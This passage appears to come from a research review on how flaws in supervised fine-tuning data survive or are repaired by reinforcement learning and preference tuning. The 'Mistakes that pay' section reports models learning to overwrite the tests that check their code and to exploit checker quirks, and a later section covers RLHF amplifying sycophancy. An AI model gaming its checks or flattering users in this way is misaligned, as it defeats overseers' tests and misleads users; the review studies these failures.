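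*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites tests on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. $J$ is therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. Random errors at either rate should slow repair but not prevent it.

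In practice, slower learning usually means a lower final score, because training stops after a fixed budget. When Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python, it scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With a $J$ of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the reward errors were right answers marked wrong, and 14.6 when most were wrong answers marked right. The theory treats those two cases as equal, so it is only a rough guide. It also fails to predict the collapse of a Llama model in the survey after 30% of its rewards were flipped, which still leaves a $J$ of 0.4.

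Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, got nearly the same score with quite noisy rewards as with clean ones. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 programming problems and, with probability $p$, reversed the results for a whole group of answers. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so the expected advantages are the clean ones multiplied by $1-2p$. At 20% noise, the +1.73 in the example above becomes +1.04 on average, still in the right direction. The final score was within one point of the clean 89.0 at noise rates up to 20%, and about two points below it at 30%. But with only 90 test problems, the margin of error at 20% noise allows for a loss of almost three points.

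Reversing the rewards of single answers did more harm than reversing those of whole groups. At a reversal rate of 10%, the model's best score was 86.4 with single reversals, 89.1 with group reversals and 90.0 with clean rewards. The advantage formula may explain the difference. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, reversing one reward gives a wrong answer an advantage of +2.65, while reversing all eight leaves every advantage at zero.

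### A wrong answer key

The random mistakes in Plesner's experiments change each time a problem is repeated in training, so they partly cancel out over several passes. Errors in reference answers don't cancel out this way because they are the same on every pass.

In 2025, two teams suggested that the correctness of the rewards might not matter much. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems with incorrect reference answers, and it scored within five points of its clean-data result on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and another Qwen model's score on the same test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without flips.

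In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined the data behind the first claim. They checked 20 supposedly wrong reference answers by hand and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different notation. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a symbolic checker and a second model to compare these with the supposed errors. They found no mistakes in that comparison in a final sample of 100. They removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems whose reference answers really were wrong.

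After training on this set, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, 10.0 points lower on AIME, and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box, so the improvement that remains with wrong answers is probably in format. The model still did better than the untrained one on single attempts, but it did up to 6.1 points worse with several attempts per problem.

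The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, averaged over the benchmarks. "Destructive" fits the top of that range, but a loss of 1.5 points is moderate when one answer in ten is wrong. Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms at 50% noise, including one designed for noisy rewards. All produced scores at least 3.1 points lower than training on clean data did.

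They object to Lv's experiment for a different reason. Randomly flipping rewards does not imitate a rule-based checker well, because such a checker makes the same mistake whenever it sees the same answer.

Real annotation errors had a similar effect. The researchers checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after reinforcement learning on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

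Yang and colleagues explain that a wrong reference answer does the most harm when the model itself produces that answer, because the matching answers then get the positive advantage. If the model never produces it, every answer in the group fails and the model learns nothing from the prompt. To compare the two cases, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems with some of the reference answers replaced. One version used text that the model would never write, and the other used a wrong answer it had just given. The table shows the average over six mathematics tests, on which the model scored 24.8 before this training.

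| Wrong reference answers | Answers the model never gives | The model's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

When 30% to 70% of the answer key is wrong, mathematics scores differ by less than two points between the two kinds of error, so the distinction matters less in mathematics than the explanation suggests. The gap is larger on three tests of science and general knowledge, where the model trained with half the key wrong averaged 57.2 with the first kind of error and 49.1 with the second.

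The wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's set also came from the model they trained. Because the model already tended to give these answers, it received about two and a half times as much reward from them as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang call the result a confirmation bias loop.

If the same teacher model writes both the SFT completions and the reference answers for reinforcement learning, an error it makes consistently will appear in both. SFT makes the wrong answer common, and reinforcement learning then rewards it instead of correcting it. Neither team tested this combination, but this outcome follows from how the update works.

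Models also differ in how many wrong answers they tolerate in the training data. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with each model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the reference answers wrong, while a Llama model got worse from 50%. In mathematics, the Llama model earned almost the same reward during training whatever the share of errors, which suggests that it was fitting the wrong answers as readily as the right ones. These results don't conflict with Zhu and Kang's, because a model can improve on its starting point and still do much worse than it would with clean training data.

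The model can sometimes help correct wrong reference answers. Yang and colleagues propose replacing a problem's reference answer with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same over several epochs and its share has been rising. At 50% noise, this method raised the average mathematics score from 35.5 to 41.9 when the wrong reference answers came from the model itself, and from 36.1 to 44.9 when they did not.

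Relying on the model's majority answer instead of an answer key is riskier. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained this way improved at first, then deteriorated quickly as its majority answers became less accurate. Removing the wrong majority answers from training kept the model stable. If SFT data taught a model one consistent error, its majority answer would be wrong from the start on the problems that need repair.

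### Mistakes that pay

A checker's most harmful mistakes are those a model can learn to trigger. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, a language model acting as judge tended to accept answers that began with a stock phrase, and eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that neither the overall error rate nor $J$ predicts such failures, because these figures don't show whether the errors follow a pattern.

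With a reward like that, reinforcement learning can amplify a flaw in the SFT data instead of repairing it. In one study in the survey, models could earn rewards by overwriting the tests meant to check their code. Six models first trained on a teacher's traces, 1.2% of which contained this trick. Two of the six began using it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the traces also found the trick, but their real performance only stopped improving. The two rates are similar, so the study is weak evidence that the traces made cheating more common, though they may have made it more severe. Filtering the traces by whether the code really worked removed the inherited behaviour.

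### Gains without any information in the reward

A rise in scores after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the reward corrected anything. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and that the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

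Researchers still disagree about the cause. The model may have already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Shao and colleagues instead attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's cap on how far one update can move a token's probability. They think clipping strengthens the model's existing tendency to reason in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that with random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper finds the bias from clipping too small to provide a training signal and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, since some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

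*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the prompt matters. Its experiments trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed greatly depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the strings, even though the rewards were random either way. The prompt can draw out a useful habit, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

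A Qwen model that recovers on MATH-500 after bad SFT might therefore have recovered with any reward. Misra and colleagues' result is less open to this doubt. They chose OLMo 2 partly because its training data is public and its developers had tested for leaked questions. But they didn't include a run with random rewards, which would have shown how much of the recovery came from rewarding correct answers.

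### Preference tuning after poor demonstrations

For the many skills that have no answer key, the later stage is usually preference tuning. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested whether it can make up for bad SFT data. They trained a larger model on completions written by a small one, which contained many natural mistakes. The tasks were GSM8K, database queries, and following instructions safely. After SFT, the larger model was better than the small one but much worse than a copy trained on correct answers.

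They then applied several rounds of DPO. This improved the model when the comparisons always favoured the better answer, but brought little or no improvement when they came from a small model of the same kind as the one that had written the completions. When a two-billion-parameter model supervised a seven-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, accuracy was 35.9% after the first round and fell with each further round, to 34.1% after the fourth.

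Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict within DPO, which has a setting that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. If the comparisons are unreliable, the limit must be strict, or the model will learn the judge's mistakes. But the model has already learned from bad completions before DPO begins, and a strict limit keeps it from changing enough to unlearn them.

They got better results by using the same comparisons to repair the SFT data. In each round of their method:

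1. They split the SFT data in half and train a separate model on each half.
2. Each model writes new answers for the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't repeat errors it has memorised.
3. The judge compares each new answer with the existing one.
4. New answers that win replace the old ones, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
5. A fresh copy of the base model trains on the revised data, so it doesn't inherit its predecessor's errors.

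This beat DPO in all four settings where the supervision came from small models. Without the comparisons, replacing answers made the results worse.

The team repeated the test with paid workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker described a "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest, but another later preferred a model's correct explanation. With a weak restraint, DPO improved the model quickly at first and then levelled off, while repairing the data kept improving it. The workers' comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable even under time pressure, so this was an easier test for DPO than the one with small models.

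These results apply only to DPO. RLHF with a separate reward model, like GRPO, scores new answers from the model throughout training and might recover more. DPO helped when the comparisons were reliable, but it may not have closed the gap with a model trained on correct answers.

Other work on preference tuning covers only part of the question. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) shows that DPO gets worse when many of the comparisons are wrong, and that adjusting the loss for the error rate helps. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) varied the amount of SFT data before DPO, but not how many errors it contained. More SFT data generally gave better results, though reasoning scores fell with the largest set. Preference tuning seems to lack a counterpart to Misra and colleagues' experiment, one that raises the share of bad SFT completions step by step while keeping the preference data the same.

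## Does a better supervised model lead to a better final model?

In Misra and colleagues' experiment, a model's score after SFT barely predicted its score after reinforcement learning. This matters because developers usually choose SFT data by the post-SFT score, and most studies of dataset size and data selection also evaluate models only after SFT.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, point out that in industry, separate teams often run supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, each with its own targets. If the final model performs poorly, it is hard to tell which stage caused the problem. Putting every candidate through both stages would show which, but one reinforcement learning run in their study took up to five days on eight GPUs, or 960 GPU-hours.

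### Where the two scores diverge

Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, varying the number of SFT examples, the number of epochs and how they chose the examples. Models from the same starting model then went through the same GRPO training on mathematics problems. The team measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after GRPO, with 64 attempts per problem.

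For the Llama model, versions that scored higher after SFT tended to have higher final scores, but the post-SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

Repetition was one reason a higher post-SFT score did not always lead to a better final model. Eight epochs on the same data gave a higher post-SFT score than two epochs did, but a visibly worse final model. Mistral's post-SFT score kept rising for four epochs, while its final score stopped improving after two. A little repetition still helped, since in most experiments two epochs on half of the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after GRPO. O'Neill and colleagues had found that new examples were better than repeated ones in every comparison, but they measured held-out loss, not accuracy.

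Short examples also produced misleading post-SFT scores. Short examples resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly and its score rises fast. After GRPO, however, models trained only on the shortest examples often did worse than models trained on a mix of lengths.

The starting model mattered as well. With more SFT examples, Mistral's post-SFT and final scores both improved. Qwen3's post-SFT score rose substantially, but its final score stayed the same, and extra epochs lowered it. Of the selections the team tried on Qwen3, only the longest examples and a mix of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest clearly raised its final score.

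### Two better predictors

Kang and colleagues looked for measurements taken after SFT that could predict the final score. One is pass@64, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in 64 attempts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems it solves 75% of the time | 40 | 20 |
| Problems it solves 25% of the time | 0 | 60 |
| Problems it never solves | 60 | 20 |
| pass@1 (average accuracy of one attempt) | 30% | 30% |
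| pass@64 | 40% | 80% |

GRPO learns only from prompts on which some attempts succeed and others fail. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is mixed with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With 16 attempts per problem, as in this study, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers is 99% for both $p = 0.75$ and $p = 0.25$. Model A therefore gets a signal from about 40 problems and model B from about 79. If GRPO taught each model to solve those problems reliably and nothing else, A would finish near 40% and B near 80%, although they started with the same accuracy.

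Estimating pass@64 takes many samples. The team drew 256 answers per problem and used the formula

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $c$ the number that are right. A problem with four right answers out of 256 has a pass@1 of 1.6% but a pass@64 of about 69%. Large $k$ reveals differences between models on hard problems that pass@1 barely registers.

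The other predictor is the loss on held-out SFT examples. It falls at first, then rises when the model starts to memorise its training data. A memorising model puts most of its probability on the solutions it has seen, so it tries fewer other valid solutions during GRPO. A rising held-out loss doesn't necessarily mean worse answers straight after SFT, but it seems to matter more when reinforcement learning follows.

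The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the final score. A value of 1 would mean the prediction put all the models in the right order.

| What varied in SFT | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
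| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is missing from the last two rows because each selection had its own validation set, so the losses weren't comparable.

Despite the hundreds of training runs, each row is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models, so the estimates of explained variation are rough. When the team fitted a line to some of the Mistral models in the second row and predicted the rest, pass@64 explained 57% of the variation, plus or minus 32 points. They left Qwen3 out of these tests because its final scores were too close together, so the predictors remain untested on the model for which the post-SFT score was least useful.

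Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, and Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that a score of zero can mean either that the model lacks a skill or that it has every skill but never combines them. In Qu's experiments with three small models on synthetic tasks, some models performed each step reliably but didn't improve under reinforcement learning because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of SFT examples showing the steps combined was enough to make reinforcement learning work.

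### When the stronger model stays ahead

Liu and colleagues found that stronger SFT models mostly kept their lead. They conclude that better SFT still gives a better final model, provided the sampling temperature keeps entropy (a measure of how varied the model's next-token choices are) near 0.3.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for heavy SFT in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained models on up to 889,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores for Llama3.2-3B on a set of mathematics tests.

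| SFT examples | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 (the s1.1 set) | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| 102,000 easy | 52.4 | 53.9 |
| 102,000 hard | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| 889,000 | 67.7 | 70.4 |

Here the final order is exactly the post-SFT order, and reinforcement learning never adds more than three points.

For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, Ding and colleagues estimated a ceiling for each SFT checkpoint by fitting an S-shaped curve to its progress during reinforcement learning and extending the curve to unlimited training. On the largest dataset, the estimated ceiling was 84.0 for a checkpoint whose held-out loss had levelled off and 80.7 for one that had received a tenth as much SFT. Both figures are extrapolations, and GSM8K supplies 1,317 of the 2,157 test problems, so its easy questions may dominate the averages.

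The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ding and colleagues recommend moving to reinforcement learning when held-out loss is within 2% of its minimum. When they trained on 102,000 easy examples until the loss was more than 10% above its minimum, the room for later improvement shrank sharply. Across their datasets, a model's lowest held-out loss had a correlation of −0.92 with its performance ceiling. The losses were comparable across datasets because they measured every model on the same 199 held-out traces. Kang and colleagues also recommend using held-out loss as a predictor when choosing the number of examples and epochs.

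The remaining disagreement comes partly from differences in how models got their higher SFT scores. Liu and colleagues and Ding and colleagues mostly raised scores by using more examples or harder ones, and those gains tended to last. The gains that disappeared in Kang and colleagues' experiments came largely from repetition and short examples.

The Llama3.2-3B scores after SFT range from 24 to 68, and reinforcement learning is unlikely to reverse differences that large. Developers more often have to choose between candidates a few points apart, where the post-SFT score is a much less reliable predictor of which final model will be better.

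Some starting models need SFT more than others. Without it, Llama3.2-3B almost never produced a correct answer for reinforcement learning to reward, while Qwen3-4B-Base evidently did. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same difference outside mathematics, in generating diagrams of business processes. SFT was essential before reinforcement learning for a Llama model but largely redundant for a Qwen model, whose diagrams captured the meaning less well after SFT.

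The reinforcement learning also differed. Kang and colleagues limited answers to about 8,000 tokens and sampled every model at a temperature of 1.0. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens in their later stages and tuned the temperature. A tight limit cuts off long solutions, which could hide the benefit of SFT on long traces. An overtrained model also gives less varied answers at any fixed temperature, so a higher temperature might restore some of that variety.

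### How much SFT is too much

In most direct tests, an intermediate amount of SFT works best. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) compares screen-navigation agents given one to five epochs of SFT before reinforcement learning. The agent given one epoch started with the lowest reward but learned fastest and finished with the highest. Qi and colleagues' results on repeated epochs support the same conclusion.

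*GIFT* (2026) varied how strongly SFT pulls a model towards the demonstrations and away from its earlier behavior. The final score always peaked at an intermediate strength. The useful strengths were limited to those below the point where the model began to overfit, as measured on held-out data, which is consistent with the other results on held-out loss.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) gives a counterexample from a task in which a model had to combine simple skills. Stopping SFT early made reinforcement learning much less effective. The final result peaked at about 3,000 SFT steps and stayed the same after another 1,000, when the model had nearly memorised the training data. Memorisation may do less harm when the task has few valid solutions to forget.

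An overtrained model may also be repairable. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) proposes merging models and resetting some neurons before reinforcement learning, which restores some of the model's ability to learn.

Developers still use large SFT stages. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports more than 290 billion tokens of SFT to prepare an agent model for reinforcement learning. Whether that is too much depends less on the total than on how much of it is repetition.

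### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Several teams in 2026 changed the SFT stage to improve the final model, even if that somewhat lowered the post-SFT score. They had to address a mismatch between the SFT loss and what GRPO needs.

A model might give one solution a probability of 0.5 and another a probability of 0.05. Raising the first to 0.9 reduces the SFT loss by 0.59, and so does raising the second to 0.09. The first solution was already almost certain to appear in 16 attempts, but the second one's chance of appearing rises from 56% to 78%, which helps GRPO far more.

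Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, formalise this idea as coverage. If $\pi_D$ is the source of the SFT answers and $\pi$ is the model, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the source's answers that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to give than the source is, so a lower value is better. It determines roughly how many attempts the model needs for its best one to match the source. Nobody can measure it directly for real data, so the team used pass@16 instead.

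Their method records the loss on every training example before SFT. During training, it skips the examples in each batch whose loss has fallen most since then and updates the model on the rest. They tested it on OLMo-3 7B with three sets of coding examples, and followed each SFT run with the same GRPO training. The table shows pass@1 on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems.

| SFT data | Standard SFT, before GRPO | TailSFT, before GRPO | Standard SFT, after GRPO | TailSFT, after GRPO |
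|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | 53.0 | 51.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 |
| Magicoder | 55.4 | 54.6 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | 58.3 | 55.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |

In all three cases, the model with the lower SFT score had the higher score after GRPO. The reversals are small, at one to four points, but pass@16 before GRPO predicted each of them.

Pass@k doesn't always predict final performance well. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on logic puzzles and found that neither pass@1 nor pass@k reliably predicted how they would rank after identical reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the SFT method with the best score before reinforcement learning had the worst score afterward.

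They attribute such reversals to training on solutions that the student would never write itself. Their method, PEAR, multiplies the loss on token $t$ of a $T$-token answer by

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x, y_{<j})}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_\beta$ is the teacher and $\gamma$ is just below 1. A token gets little weight if the student is much less likely than the teacher to continue as the solution does. During reinforcement learning, the student would rarely reach that continuation anyway. In practice the method caps the ratios, because a product of thousands of them would be unstable.

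On mathematics, PEAR raised average accuracy after GRPO by 4 to 6 points on three base models and by 25 points on a model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The 25-point gain mostly reflects a weak baseline. After standard SFT and GRPO, the distilled model scored 1% on AIME24, so standard SFT had probably damaged it badly.

A developer can also keep the same training method and change the data. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) describes a way to select correct solutions that take different routes to the answer. Simple rules label the steps in each solution and summarise their order. The method then groups similar solutions and picks examples within each group that are as different from each other as possible. On a pool of two million solutions, this takes about three hours without a GPU.

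OLMo3-7B was trained on either the diverse set or a set of similar solutions, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The model trained on the diverse set solved 1,133 puzzles that the other missed, and missed only 53 that the other solved. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, since nobody would choose near-identical solutions on purpose. On three public datasets, the method's average final scores were 1.2% to 10.8% higher, in relative terms, than those from random choice and four other selection methods.

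The proposed explanation is that training on diverse solutions gives GRPO more prompts with mixed outcomes. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on diverse solutions had mixed outcomes on 54.7% of prompts, compared with 46.9% for the other model, despite slightly lower accuracy. But the test used only 64 prompts, so the difference is five prompts (35 against 30), and the final scores are much stronger evidence.

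The same team compared the effects of varying the answers and varying the prompts. Drawing the same total number of solutions from twelve teachers instead of one raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@64 on unfamiliar puzzles by about 18 points after reinforcement learning. Expanding the SFT data from 16 to 399 kinds of puzzle added at most 6.4 points. Some of the twelve teachers may simply have been better, which could explain part of the gain, but the result fits Lambert's emphasis on completions. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) likewise argues that earlier work concentrated on varying the questions and neglected varying the solutions to each one.

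### Training both stages together

Some methods merge the two stages by adding the SFT loss to the reinforcement learning objective, so that the model copies demonstrations and learns from its own attempts at the same time. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that this consistently improves on using either objective alone, but that SFT followed by reinforcement learning typically gives the highest reported performance when a reliable reward is available.

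Ding and colleagues compared running SFT and reinforcement learning as separate stages with methods that combine them, using Qwen2.5-7B. SFT alone reached 76.9, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 78.1. LUFFY, one of the combined methods, had an estimated ceiling of 72.7. The comparison isn't equal, because the combined methods trained on about 37,000 problems while SFT had 889,000 examples. The team says the combined methods did worse on the full set, which would be a serious limitation. For now, keeping the stages separate but choosing the SFT model with the next stage in mind looks like the safer option.

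### Choosing for the whole sequence

Lambert gives sound advice in the RLHF Book to get the whole sequence right, but he doesn't explain there how to do so without running every candidate to the end. Kang and colleagues suggest a procedure that takes less compute. A developer first discards candidates that have both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another model trained on the same kind of data, then ranks the rest by pass@64. The developer can predict actual final scores by running reinforcement learning on a few candidates and fitting a line to the results. Judging candidates by their early progress in reinforcement learning is riskier, because the one that improves fastest at first may not end with the highest score.

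This procedure depends on a program that can recognise a right answer among 64 attempts. Such programs exist for mathematics and code. For advice, writing and conversation, a developer would have to rely on a reward model, and generating 64 attempts makes it more likely that one scores well only because of the reward model's mistakes. Kang and colleagues tested only mathematics with GRPO and left preference tuning to later work.

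## Which flaws survive later training?

Choosing an SFT model by pass@64 works only for behaviour that a program can check. SFT data also teaches a model tone, verbal habits and ways to handle rare cases, and the rewards in later training may not measure any of these.

### The ideal result of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the SFT model's probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the new model's probability, $R(y)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

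$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the derivation adds a multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

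and therefore

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's new probability is its SFT probability times a factor that depends only on its reward, rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as a Bayesian update, with the SFT model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

The table applies the formula to an invented prompt. The reward model gives correct answers a reward of 1, plus 0.2 if they flatter the user.

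| Answer | Reward | After SFT | Ideal result, $\beta = 0.2$ | Ideal result, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual method | 1 | 30% | 83.0% | 34.2% |
| Correct, unusual method | 1 | 3% | 8.3% | 3.4% |
| Correct, with flattery | 1.2 | 1% | 7.5% | 62.3% |
| Wrong | 0 | 66% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Correct, but never given | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If SFT leaves a model ten times as likely to use one method as another, and both earn the same reward, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty preserves that ratio. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that weakening the penalty doesn't help the rarer method catch up. Likewise, a flaw that doesn't affect the reward stays as common relative to equally rewarded answers as it was after SFT.

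An answer with zero probability stays at zero. Real language models give every answer some probability, but the formula overstates how much training would raise very unlikely ones. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it would raise a right answer from one in a billion to about 33% if all other answers were wrong. In practice, training would need about a billion samples to find that answer once.

The share of flattering answers rises from 1% to 62% under the weaker penalty, although their reward is only slightly higher. If filtering the SFT data had first cut that share to 0.01%, the same reinforcement learning would have raised it to only 1.6%. Cleaning the SFT data can therefore matter even when the reward is flawed.

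Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the flaw and 0 if it doesn't. The share of flawed answers then changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(g(y),\,e^{R(y)/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{R(y)/\beta}\right]}$$

The flaw spreads if flawed answers have a higher average $e^{R/\beta}$ than sound ones, which can happen even when their average reward is lower. Suppose every sound answer earns 0.5, while 5% of flawed answers earn 3 and the rest earn nothing, for an average of 0.15. Flawed answers become rarer with $\beta$ at 10 but more common with $\beta$ at 1, because the exponential then gives the few high rewards much more weight. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement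 were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

### How real training differs

Real training takes a limited number of steps, learns only from the answers it samples, and uses one set of weights for all prompts. It also tends to lose rare answers that the formula would keep. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward makes a model favour a few of several equally good answers, and that the penalty only opposes this tendency. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts the same narrowing when the penalty is weak and the model can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. A flaw in the most common correct answer could therefore become more common even if it doesn't affect the reward.

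Shared weights also let a habit spread beyond the prompts on which it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest.

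During training, mentions of goblins increased by almost the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward didn't apply. OpenAI later found many goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did. The company describes a loop in which reinforcement learning rewards a habit, the model's answers become SFT data, and the next model starts out with the habit. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the SFT data from other causes, but the formula would predict this loop.

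### Cases missing from the SFT data

A gap in coverage is a different kind of flaw, because every example may be correct. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested whether reinforcement learning can fill such a gap. They trained a four-billion-parameter medical model to question simulated patients with chest or abdominal pain and then choose an action, such as emergency treatment. The reward was based on the action and the patient's hidden condition, with 0.03 subtracted for each question. In one high-risk case, asking four questions and then choosing emergency treatment earned 0.83, while admitting the patient after one question earned 0.17.

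Murphy and Saenz's SFT dialogues followed the best possible strategy but included too few high-risk patients. When they removed all the high-risk dialogues, the model never chose emergency treatment in any sample, so reinforcement learning would have had no such choices to reward. When they kept 30% of those dialogues, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of samples. They tried to repair only this second model, using two variants of GRPO. One gave extra reward for informative questions, and the other trained questioning and deciding separately.

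They tested the models on 200 new patients, 14 of them high-risk, with 12 attempts per patient. The "near-best" columns count patients for whom at least one attempt earned a reward within 0.03 of the best strategy's.

| Model | Average reward, all patients | Average reward, high-risk | Near-best, high-risk | Near-best, low-risk | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.337 | −0.285 | 14 of 14 | 92% | 3.0 |
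| Extra reward for questions | 0.236 | 0.092 | 2 of 14 | 45% | 2.2 |
| Separate training | 0.292 | 0.040 | 5 of 14 | 16% | 4.3 |

Neither variant closed the gap. Both avoided the worst outcomes for high-risk patients more often, but they nearly lost the ability to handle those patients well and did worse on average across all patients.

The sampling limit can't explain this failure, because the SFT model produced a near-best dialogue for every high-risk patient within 12 attempts. The training run may have included too few of these patients. Its settings imply about 240 groups of dialogues, and at the rate in the test sets, only about 15 would have been with high-risk patients. The other 225 or so pushed the shared weights towards whatever worked for ordinary cases.

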